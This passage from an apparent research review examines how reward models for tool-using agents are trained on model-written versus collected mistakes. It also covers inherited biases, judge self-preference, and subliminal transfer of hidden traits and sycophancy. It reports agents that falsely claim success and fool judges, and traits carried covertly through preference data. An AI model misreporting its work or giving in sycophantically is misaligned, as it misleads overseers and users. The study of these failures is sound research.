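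Li, Yao and colleagues collected wrong actions in two ways. In the first, they gave a model the correct run up to a certain step and asked for the next action. If the action's tool or main arguments differed from the reference, they used it as the negative. They never executed it in the environment, and the next step started again from the correct history. Everything before the mistake is therefore right, which makes the pair easy to interpret, but the data never includes the confusion that follows a mistake.

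In the second method, the model attempts the whole task freely, and the pipeline keeps only the failed runs. A language model then compares each run with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes the correct action. Li, Yao and colleagues used this method for BFCL and ToolSandbox, two of their four sources. It captures the messier histories that agents produce in practice. However, the negative is now a genuine mistake and a language model writes the positive, which is the reverse of most of TARA. A reward model can learn to recognise corrections written by a language model as easily as mistakes written by one, so collecting genuine negatives doesn't by itself prevent it from relying on surface patterns.

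The difference between written and real mistakes can also be measured. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) built training data for models that answer questions about sound recordings. They gave Qwen3-Next-80B the question, the correct reasoning and answer, and a detailed text description of the recording. They asked it to write reasoning of the same length and format that went wrong because of a misheard or misinterpreted detail. As an alternative, they had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model they planned to train, answer the questions and kept the reasoning behind its wrong answers.

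They then used Qwen2.5-Omni to calculate the average negative log-probability per token for each kind of text. A lower figure means the model is more likely to generate that text.

| Reasoning | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, from the source dataset | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| Wrong, written on request | 2.51 | 1.95 |
| Wrong, from Qwen2.5-Omni itself | 0.77 | 1.62 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the tokens of its own wrong reasoning a typical probability of about 46%, compared with 8% for wrong reasoning written on request. But it gave the dataset's correct reasoning almost as low a probability as the written mistakes. Most of the gap must therefore come from style and format, and little from the type of mistake. Fine-tuning on correct reasoning in the dataset's format reduced the gap in log probability from 1.74 to 0.33.

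Evidence on the types of mistake is thinner. The model Di and colleagues used to write mistakes produced a different mix of them than ordinary wrong solutions contain. Kim and colleagues asked graduate students whether the written mistakes were believable confusions, and 77% of the judgements were positive. That figure is a rough impression at best, because the students agreed with each other on only 66% of the items, and ratings this lopsided would produce about 65% agreement by chance.

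### Whether training on written mistakes transfers

The most striking evidence for the third step comes from arithmetic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach three small models to notice and fix their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and in Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid. They wrote a program to insert errors into correct solutions, so these are rule-altered mistakes. After each one, the program added a line admitting the mistake and then the correct step:

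```
inserted error:  Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252.
recognition:     Ah! I made a mistake
correction:      Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252.
```

A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four such errors. The training loss excluded the wrong steps themselves, so the models learned to respond to errors without learning to make them.

To make the inserted errors realistic, Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes that fine-tuned models made in multiplication, such as adding a carry that shouldn't be there, and designed six types of error to match. They checked the match by taking 100 faulty solutions from each model and having the program generate 10,000 candidate errors for the step that went wrong. The candidates included the model's exact mistake in 95% to 99% of cases.

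The researchers then gave each model a solution that stopped right after its first error and checked whether the model's next line acknowledged the mistake. The real errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Noticed inserted errors | Noticed real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
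| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models didn't always fix the errors they detected. In multiplication, Qwen2.5-Math corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the real ones, and it sometimes identified a mistake and then repeated it. The training also improved the final answers only a little. Accuracy in multiplication rose slightly or not at all, and accuracy in Sudoku rose by about 10 points for two of the three models.

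The models may have missed errors that the program had reproduced faithfully partly because of which problems the errors fall in. Suppose a model gets 95 of every 100 additions right. A program that inserts errors at random will put about 95% of them in sums the model can do, so the model only has to notice that the result differs from the answer it would have given. Its own errors all fall in the other five sums, where it has no better answer to compare. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that the models learned to correct inserted errors but not the context-dependent ones they are prone to make. They also considered whether checking a step was too hard for the models, but the failure persisted even when checking was much easier than solving.

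A reward model is in a better position, because it usually judges another model's answers and may not share that model's weaknesses. This advantage shrinks when the two models are related, as when IBM ToolRM, which started from Qwen2.5, judges Qwen3. Wu and colleagues' result also suggests an easy way to improve written mistakes. A pipeline could first find the requests that models often get wrong, then ask for written mistakes on those instead of spreading them evenly across all requests.

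Li, Yao and colleagues ran a more direct test with reward models for tool use. They gave a language model a correct run and asked it to find a step where a mistake was likely and write the mistaken version. The prompt also specified the type of error, such as a wrong tool or made-up information. They did this for GTA and ToolTalk, two tests of tool-using agents. They then trained two kinds of reward model on the results and tested them on mistakes that models had really made. On GTA, both improved by more than 22%. On ToolTalk, one got slightly worse and the other slightly better.

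The 22% is a relative gain, and the starting point isn't clear. The same kind of reward model, trained by reinforcement learning on collected mistakes, scored 84.7% on GTA, and a further 22% would take it past 100%. The more likely starting point is the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 63.5%. In that case, training on the written mistakes raised accuracy to about 77% or higher, so the reward model learned something from them about real mistakes.

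The GTA test has 118 pairs and the ToolTalk test has 86, so a few pairs can noticeably change the score. Li, Yao and colleagues inserted the mistakes into correct runs from these benchmarks, and they don't say whether they kept those runs separate from the test tasks. If they didn't, the reward models could have seen some of the tests' correct actions during training.

Another of their experiments weakens the third step because *collected* mistakes transferred badly. They trained Qwen3-4B on 542 pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox, then tested it on new tasks from those benchmarks and on two unfamiliar benchmarks, GTA and ToolTalk. The figures below are simple averages of the two benchmarks in each group.

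| Training on collected mistakes | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| Supervised, on the correct choice | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Supervised, on reasoning and the correct choice | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 79.0% |

In the supervised versions, the model learned to imitate the correct choice, with or without an explanation from GPT-5-mini. Both versions improved greatly on the familiar benchmarks but got worse on the unfamiliar ones, by 20.4% and 13.6% in relative terms. For the last version, Li, Yao and colleagues trained a supervised model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its own reasoning ended in the correct choice. This version improved by 21.8% on the unfamiliar benchmarks.

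Since every version learned from collected mistakes, written negatives can't explain the decline. The corrections may be the cause. A language model wrote the better action in the free runs that supplied the training data, so a model trained by imitation may have learned to prefer that writer's style. Whatever the cause, changing the training method made a larger difference than any yet measured between written and collected mistakes in tool use.

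The small model trained with reinforcement learning chose the labelled action on 86.4% of the BFCL pairs, while GPT-5 chose it on 44.1%. The small model probably doesn't understand tool calls that much better than GPT-5 does. It had trained on 243 pairs from the same benchmark and may have learned how the labels work there. But that wouldn't explain its 84.7% on GTA, so it must also have learned something more general.

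Kim and colleagues made the only direct comparison of the two sources here, although they trained models to answer questions about audio and not reward models. They used three tests of audio understanding:

| Training | Source of the wrong reasoning | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale fine-tuning | The model itself | 72.9% | 58.3% | 64.4% |
| | Written on request | 74.6% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
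| Full two-stage training | The model itself | 77.9% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| | Written on request | 78.2% | 63.7% | 66.0% |

In the small-scale version, the model learned to imitate text that starts with wrong reasoning and then corrects it. Training on written mistakes gave better results on two of the three tests, but the larger amount of data alone could explain this. From the same 50,000 questions, the pipeline produced 31,400 usable examples with written mistakes and 4,100 with the model's own.

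The two-stage version is closer to reward modelling, because its second stage is direct preference optimisation, which uses the same form of loss. In this version, the two sources differed by at most 0.3 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and chance could easily produce differences that small. If real mistakes had the large advantage that the third step implies, some of it should have appeared here.

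Earlier results in neighbouring fields are also mixed. Training on written negatives alone improved Wang, Kulikov and colleagues' judge but ruined Zhang, Tang and colleagues' search model. A fair test for tool use would pair each request with both a written and a collected negative, train one reward model on each kind, and test both on mistakes from models that supplied none of the training negatives. IBM ToolRM's 180,000 requests would be a good place to start, since half of the data already exists.

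### Why real mistakes run short

The best practical argument for written mistakes is that they are easier to get in large numbers. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.5% of a sample of their source questions correctly. At that rate, 50,000 questions should produce around 13,750 wrong answers. The pipeline produced only 4,100 examples, because the model had to give its reasoning along with the wrong answer and the later correction had to pass a check. A second round of sampling added 4,300 more, but 1,800 were for questions the first round had already covered.

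Mistakes that models make on their own become rarer as models improve. Collecting one mistake takes about five attempts with a model that fails 20% of the time, and about a hundred with one that fails 1% of the time. A larger share of the apparent mistakes are also correct answers marked wrong. Suppose 1% of a dataset's reference answers are faulty and a pipeline treats every mismatch with the reference as a mistake. Faulty references then cause about one in twenty of the apparent mistakes from the model that fails 20% of the time, but about half of those from the model that fails 1% of the time. A collection method that worked well with weak models can therefore produce many mislabelled negatives with strong ones.

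Collected mistakes can also become outdated. FC-RewardBench appeared in 2025, and Li, Tu and colleagues soon described its wrong calls as "too trivial for powerful RMs to differentiate". This isn't surprising, since almost half of those calls came from a model with half a billion parameters. Li, Tu and colleagues then collected new mistakes from seven stronger models, including OpenAI o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than writing harder ones. This is a reason to repeat the collection regularly, and to write mistakes only when repeating it costs too much.

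Kim and colleagues add that mistakes from a single model make the dataset specific to that model's weaknesses, and so less useful for training other models. IBM ToolRM's pool of 11 models reduces this problem, but its results with xLAM-2 suggest that some of it may remain.

Written mistakes also let the developer control what the data covers. Li, Yao and colleagues' prompt has a slot for the type of error, so a pipeline could request the cases that a collection lacks. Requests that need no tool call, where IBM ToolRM is weak, are an obvious candidate. So are rare but serious mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, which a good model might not make once in thousands of attempts. A sensible mixture would use collected mistakes for common errors and written ones for the gaps. However, in the search experiments, mixing a few written negatives with many real ones lowered performance until Zhang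 and colleagues improved the writing or changed the training.

### Collecting failures at scale

For some tasks, writing a believable failure would take more work than collecting a real one. A computer-use agent can take up to a hundred steps, each with a screenshot, a thought and an action, and all of these would need to be consistent in a fake failure. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models judge such runs, then collected real failures to train better judges.

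Sun and colleagues' benchmark has 1,019 runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 27 models tested as judges, was right 89.7% of the time, and 69.7% of the time on the 284 hardest runs.

In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted a task that the agent hadn't finished. They relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while showing different screenshots barely affected accuracy. An agent that confidently reports success after failing can therefore easily fool a judge. A pipeline that collects real failures gets such reports without extra work.

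To build the training set, Sun and colleagues ran agents from five model families on a much larger pool of tasks and added runs from public datasets. Language models had written some of the tasks, including about a quarter of those for Windows and Ubuntu, but the agents' failures were real. Several strong judges then assessed each run, and the pipeline kept only the runs on which they agreed almost unanimously, about 85% of the total. From more than 320,000 verdicts, the pipeline produced 96,600 training examples, each with a judge's written reasoning.

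Sun and colleagues used these to train OS-Shepherd, a pair of reward models. The smaller one started from Qwen3.5-9B and changed as follows:

| Model | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Failures caught, hard runs | Successes accepted, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.9% | 98.9% | 14.1% | 97.7% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.0% | 86.6% | 57.6% | 66.3% |

Much of this change is greater strictness, since the model now rejects more successful runs too. The average of the two rates still rose, from 79.4% to 86.3% on the full benchmark and from 55.9% to 61.9% on the hard runs, so the model also became better at telling successful runs from failed ones. On three benchmarks from other projects, it again caught more failures and accepted somewhat fewer successes, but the average stayed roughly the same, so the strictness transferred better than the improved judgement.

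Strictness is valuable in its own right in reinforcement learning, because accepting a false success rewards the agent for failing. Price also matters when a training run needs tens of thousands of verdicts. A single pass over the whole benchmark cost $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B and about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Labelling is the weak point. Sun and colleagues found that strong judges tend to make the same mistakes, usually by being too lenient. A failed run that every judge accepts enters the training set as a success, and the pipeline usually drops one that only some accept. The most instructive failures are therefore most likely to be missing or mislabelled. Sun and colleagues partly make up for this with a second training stage, which uses reinforcement learning on false successes that the model recognises in some attempts but not in others. But that stage draws on the same training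 set, so it can't recover a failure that every judge accepted.

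## Errors and biases inherited from the writing model

A reward model can inherit faulty verdicts from the models that produced its data, as well as other kinds of faults from the wrong answers, tool calls and rationales they wrote.

### Rationales that ignore the observation

In a sound tool-use record, the rationale follows from the tool's result and the score follows from the rationale. TARA's filters don't enforce this, and the rationale loss trains Themis to predict GPT-4's rationale even if GPT-4 didn't base it on the tool's result.

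The fight-or-flight example from the second section shows what can go wrong. The answer explained that the fight-or-flight response helps people survive by preparing the body to react quickly. After an empty search returned a dictionary entry for "none", Themis rejected the answer because it didn't discuss how staying calm might help, and scored it −2.45.

Li and colleagues present this as robustness because, in their view, writing a rationale makes Themis reflect on the evidence instead of accepting what a tool returns. They also mark the low score as agreeing with human preference. They have a point, because search engines do return useless results, and a reward model that treated the dictionary entry as evidence would be worse.

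But a model that ignored every observation could have written the same rationale, so the example can't show that Themis weighed the result and rejected it. The rationale also misstates the question. The user asked why people have the other response, and the answer partly explains that, but the rationale treats the question as asking why staying calm may work better. It also calls the answer incorrect without identifying a false statement in it.

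Another printed example is harder to explain as robustness. The question is what the trails behind aircraft consist of, and the answer being scored is water vapour. Themis searched Google, found a description of "condensed water vapor", and wrote a rationale supporting the answer. It then searched Wikipedia and found that the trails are mainly water in the form of ice crystals. Themis repeated its first rationale word for word, including the quotation from Google, and scored the answer 8.45. The Wikipedia result was relevant and differed slightly from the answer, but it had no visible effect on the reasoning. The benchmark counts water vapour as the correct answer, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

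Two examples are too few to show how common this is, and it probably varies by tool. Themis ranked every Weather pair correctly, which it could hardly have done without using the observations. The risk is greater for the two search tools, which account for 69% of the training pairs, because GPT-4 could often judge those answers from memory. Themis may then learn to imitate GPT-4's judgments without relying on the search results.

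A pipeline could run the altered-observation test described earlier on both the rationale agent and the finished reward model. Someone would still have to read a sample of the unchanged verdicts, because the agent may have had good reason to distrust the false result.

### Mistakes that models share

For the WikiSearch pairs, GPT-4 wrote the wrong answer, chose the search and wrote the rationale, so a gap in its knowledge could affect all three. Suppose a novel appeared in a magazine in 1925 and as a book in 1926, and the dataset gives 1926 as its publication date. If GPT-4 doesn't know about the magazine version, it might write 1925 as the wrong answer, search for the book's date and reject 1925. All three would be consistent with each other, even though 1925 is arguably an acceptable answer.

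Using a different model for each step helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on large public benchmarks and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99%. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

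In the legal benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Models can make the same error because they share a misconception, but also because a wrong option is tempting or the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and Claude models made some of the same confident errors on a science test. That comparison included only 12 shared errors, and its result was not statistically significant. The larger studies still show that agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

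A related concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. This is hard to measure because a model that writes well may deserve the high scores it gives itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted judgements of the same answers.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as judges and found that eight favoured their own text, nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the strongest preferences for its own text, while an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, had almost none. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version of a judge has the same bias as the old one.

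*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of image captions, along with signs that Qwen models favour one another. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a preference for model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

In TARA, a judge that preferred model-written text would tend to favour the wrong answer, because most of the negatives that GPT-4 wrote are paired with positives from datasets of human-written text. This preference couldn't reverse the labels, which don't depend on GPT-4's opinion, but it could make the rationales too lenient. The risk is greater when a judge assigns the labels, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Coman and colleagues. The risk is probably lower for bare tool calls, since they contain little prose.

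Running a tool is the best protection against shared mistakes, because a calculator doesn't reproduce GPT-4's errors. But this works only if the tool call tests the point GPT-4 gets wrong.

### Narrow variety and repeated training

Language models make some kinds of mistake much more often than others. GPT-4's thousands of contradictions about swimming pools, described earlier, show how repetitive even a single round of writing can be. If another model learns from that output and then writes the next dataset, rare kinds of mistake can disappear. Repeated training on model output can make models worse, a decline researchers call "model collapse".

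A simple calculation shows how variety is lost and why keeping the original data helps. Start with n wrong answers of various types. Suppose each new model reproduces those types in exactly the proportions of its training data, then writes n more answers. Variety here means the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, are of different types. On average, sampling changes it as follows:

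```
new answers replace the old data:   variety × (1 − 1/n)
new answers join the old data:      variety × (1 − 1/(n × (k + 1)²)),  in round k
```

With 100 answers per round, the share of the original variety that remains is:

| Rounds | New answers replace the old | New answers join the old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.4% |

When the old data stays, each round changes a smaller fraction of the total, so the losses soon nearly stop. This supports the usual advice to add model-written data to the original data instead of replacing it.

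However, the calculation assumes that each model is a perfect imitator. Real models have biases that push their writing in the same direction every round, while the original data becomes a shrinking part of the mixture and would make up less than 1% after 100 rounds. Keeping the original data guards against random losses but doesn't make the new answers varied.

TARA is a much milder case. GPT-4 wrote its negatives in one round, and Li and colleagues didn't train GPT-4 on them to write more. Most of the positives came from human-made datasets, so they couldn't drift towards GPT-4's habits. With this many negatives, only very rare mistakes go missing by chance. A mistake that GPT-4 would make once in 10,000 answers has about a 45% chance of being absent from the 7,958 negatives it wrote for the training set. A strong tendency to write certain kinds of mistake would narrow the data far more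 than chance does.

Repeated rounds of training on model-written judgments aren't always harmful. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues' judge improved over five such rounds, probably because real users' questions and a fixed set of labels gave each round a point of reference.

Later pipelines in which models also write the requests and the correct calls have less protection against inherited errors and biases. If those models were trained on similar datasets, the new data is more than one round of model generation removed from human writing. Developers can limit this by keeping the questions and answers that people wrote, and by collecting real requests as well as invented ones.

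### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
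3. Fine-tune another model, the student, on 10,000 of these sequences without the instruction.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the student and teacher starting with the same weights. In that case, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that began with different weights.

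Tang, Anand and Paulo found some transfer of teachers' animal preferences to their students. They tested small models from the Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with controls whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
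|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore isn't strictly necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. The effect can also depend on the system prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues found that a Qwen student answered "wolf" about 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training. In their experiments, the effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo did observe it when they trained all the weights of one small Pythia model.

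Preference pairs can pass traits between model families more strongly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B abandoned correct answers when the user objected 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation and 32% afterwards, although the training pairs contained no clear examples of this behaviour. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in to a user.

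Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Imitating only the preferred answers produced less than half of the original increase. The student had evidently learned from the difference between the two models' answers.

The mathematics of preference learning explains why. Suppose one model writes all the positives and another writes all the negatives, each seeing only the question. With unlimited data, the score that best fits the labels is, up to a constant for each question:

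```
score = log P(answer | question), for the writer of the positives
      − log P(answer | question), for the writer of the negatives
```

Anything the first writer does more often than the second raises the score, whether or not it improves the answer. If the first writer were 22.5 times as likely as the second to give in to a user, giving in would add about 3.1 to the score, which is the natural logarithm of 22.5. Blank and colleagues use this reasoning for direct preference optimisation, but it applies equally to a reward model trained with the loss from the first section.

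For TARA, this suggests that written negatives could teach the reward model the opposite of GPT-4's traits. GPT-4 wrote the worse answer in those pairs, so training favors giving lower scores to whatever GPT-4 does more often than people do. The formula is only a rough guide, because GPT-4 saw the positive before writing the negative. Themis learns to imitate the thoughts and rationales directly, so those push it toward GPT-4's traits instead. Themis and GPT-4 don't share a base model, which should weaken any purely subliminal effect, but ordinary prose can carry more than strings of numbers can.

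*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the model that writes synthetic data and the prompts given to that model affect the traits a student agent acquires. The experiments trained students by imitation, so they don't show what would happen under reinforcement learning.

### Hidden traits in labels and scores

A model can also pass on a trait by judging answers without writing any. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary model write number sequences and a copy of it with a preference for cats choose the best and worst sequences. Direct preference optimisation on these choices raised the ordinary model's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control. Swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9 points. However, they subtracted a neutral judge's scores to isolate the effect of the bias, which an ordinary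 pipeline wouldn't do.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed that subtraction and used the judge's full scores as rewards. The students wrote only numbers or invented syllables, and a judge with a favourite animal scored what they wrote. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge and animals, the student's preference shifted detectably towards the judge's favourite. The shifts were small, and they changed which animals the students named in only two combinations. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

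These results suggest that a reward model with a hidden trait could pass it on during reinforcement learning, mainly to a related model. They don't show how the reward model would acquire the trait. No one appears to have published a test of whether a separately trained reward model picks up a hidden trait from its preference pairs.

The closest evidence is about values that a reward model inherits from its base model, rather than from the model that wrote its training data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and friendship. The difference remained when Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data.

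Reading individual pairs may not reveal a hidden trait. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious examples with little effect on their student's tendency to give in. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) examine the whole dataset instead. Their method searches for a written instruction that would lead a model to prefer the answers marked as preferred in the data. They tested it on sets of 25,000 real preference pairs selected to encourage flattery or malice. For almost every student model, at least one search produced an instruction that described the trait. They tried the method only on data built to contain a hidden effect, so it may work less well on ordinary data.

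A direct test on reward models would take fairly few resources. A researcher could give the model that writes the negatives an irrelevant preference, remove every mention of it from the pairs, and train a reward model on them. The reward model could then score answers that express the preference. Comparing these scores with those from a control, trained on pairs whose negatives came from a model without the added preference, would show whether the preference had carried over. Repeating the test with a reward model from another family would show how much the effect depends on the writing model and reward model sharing a base model.
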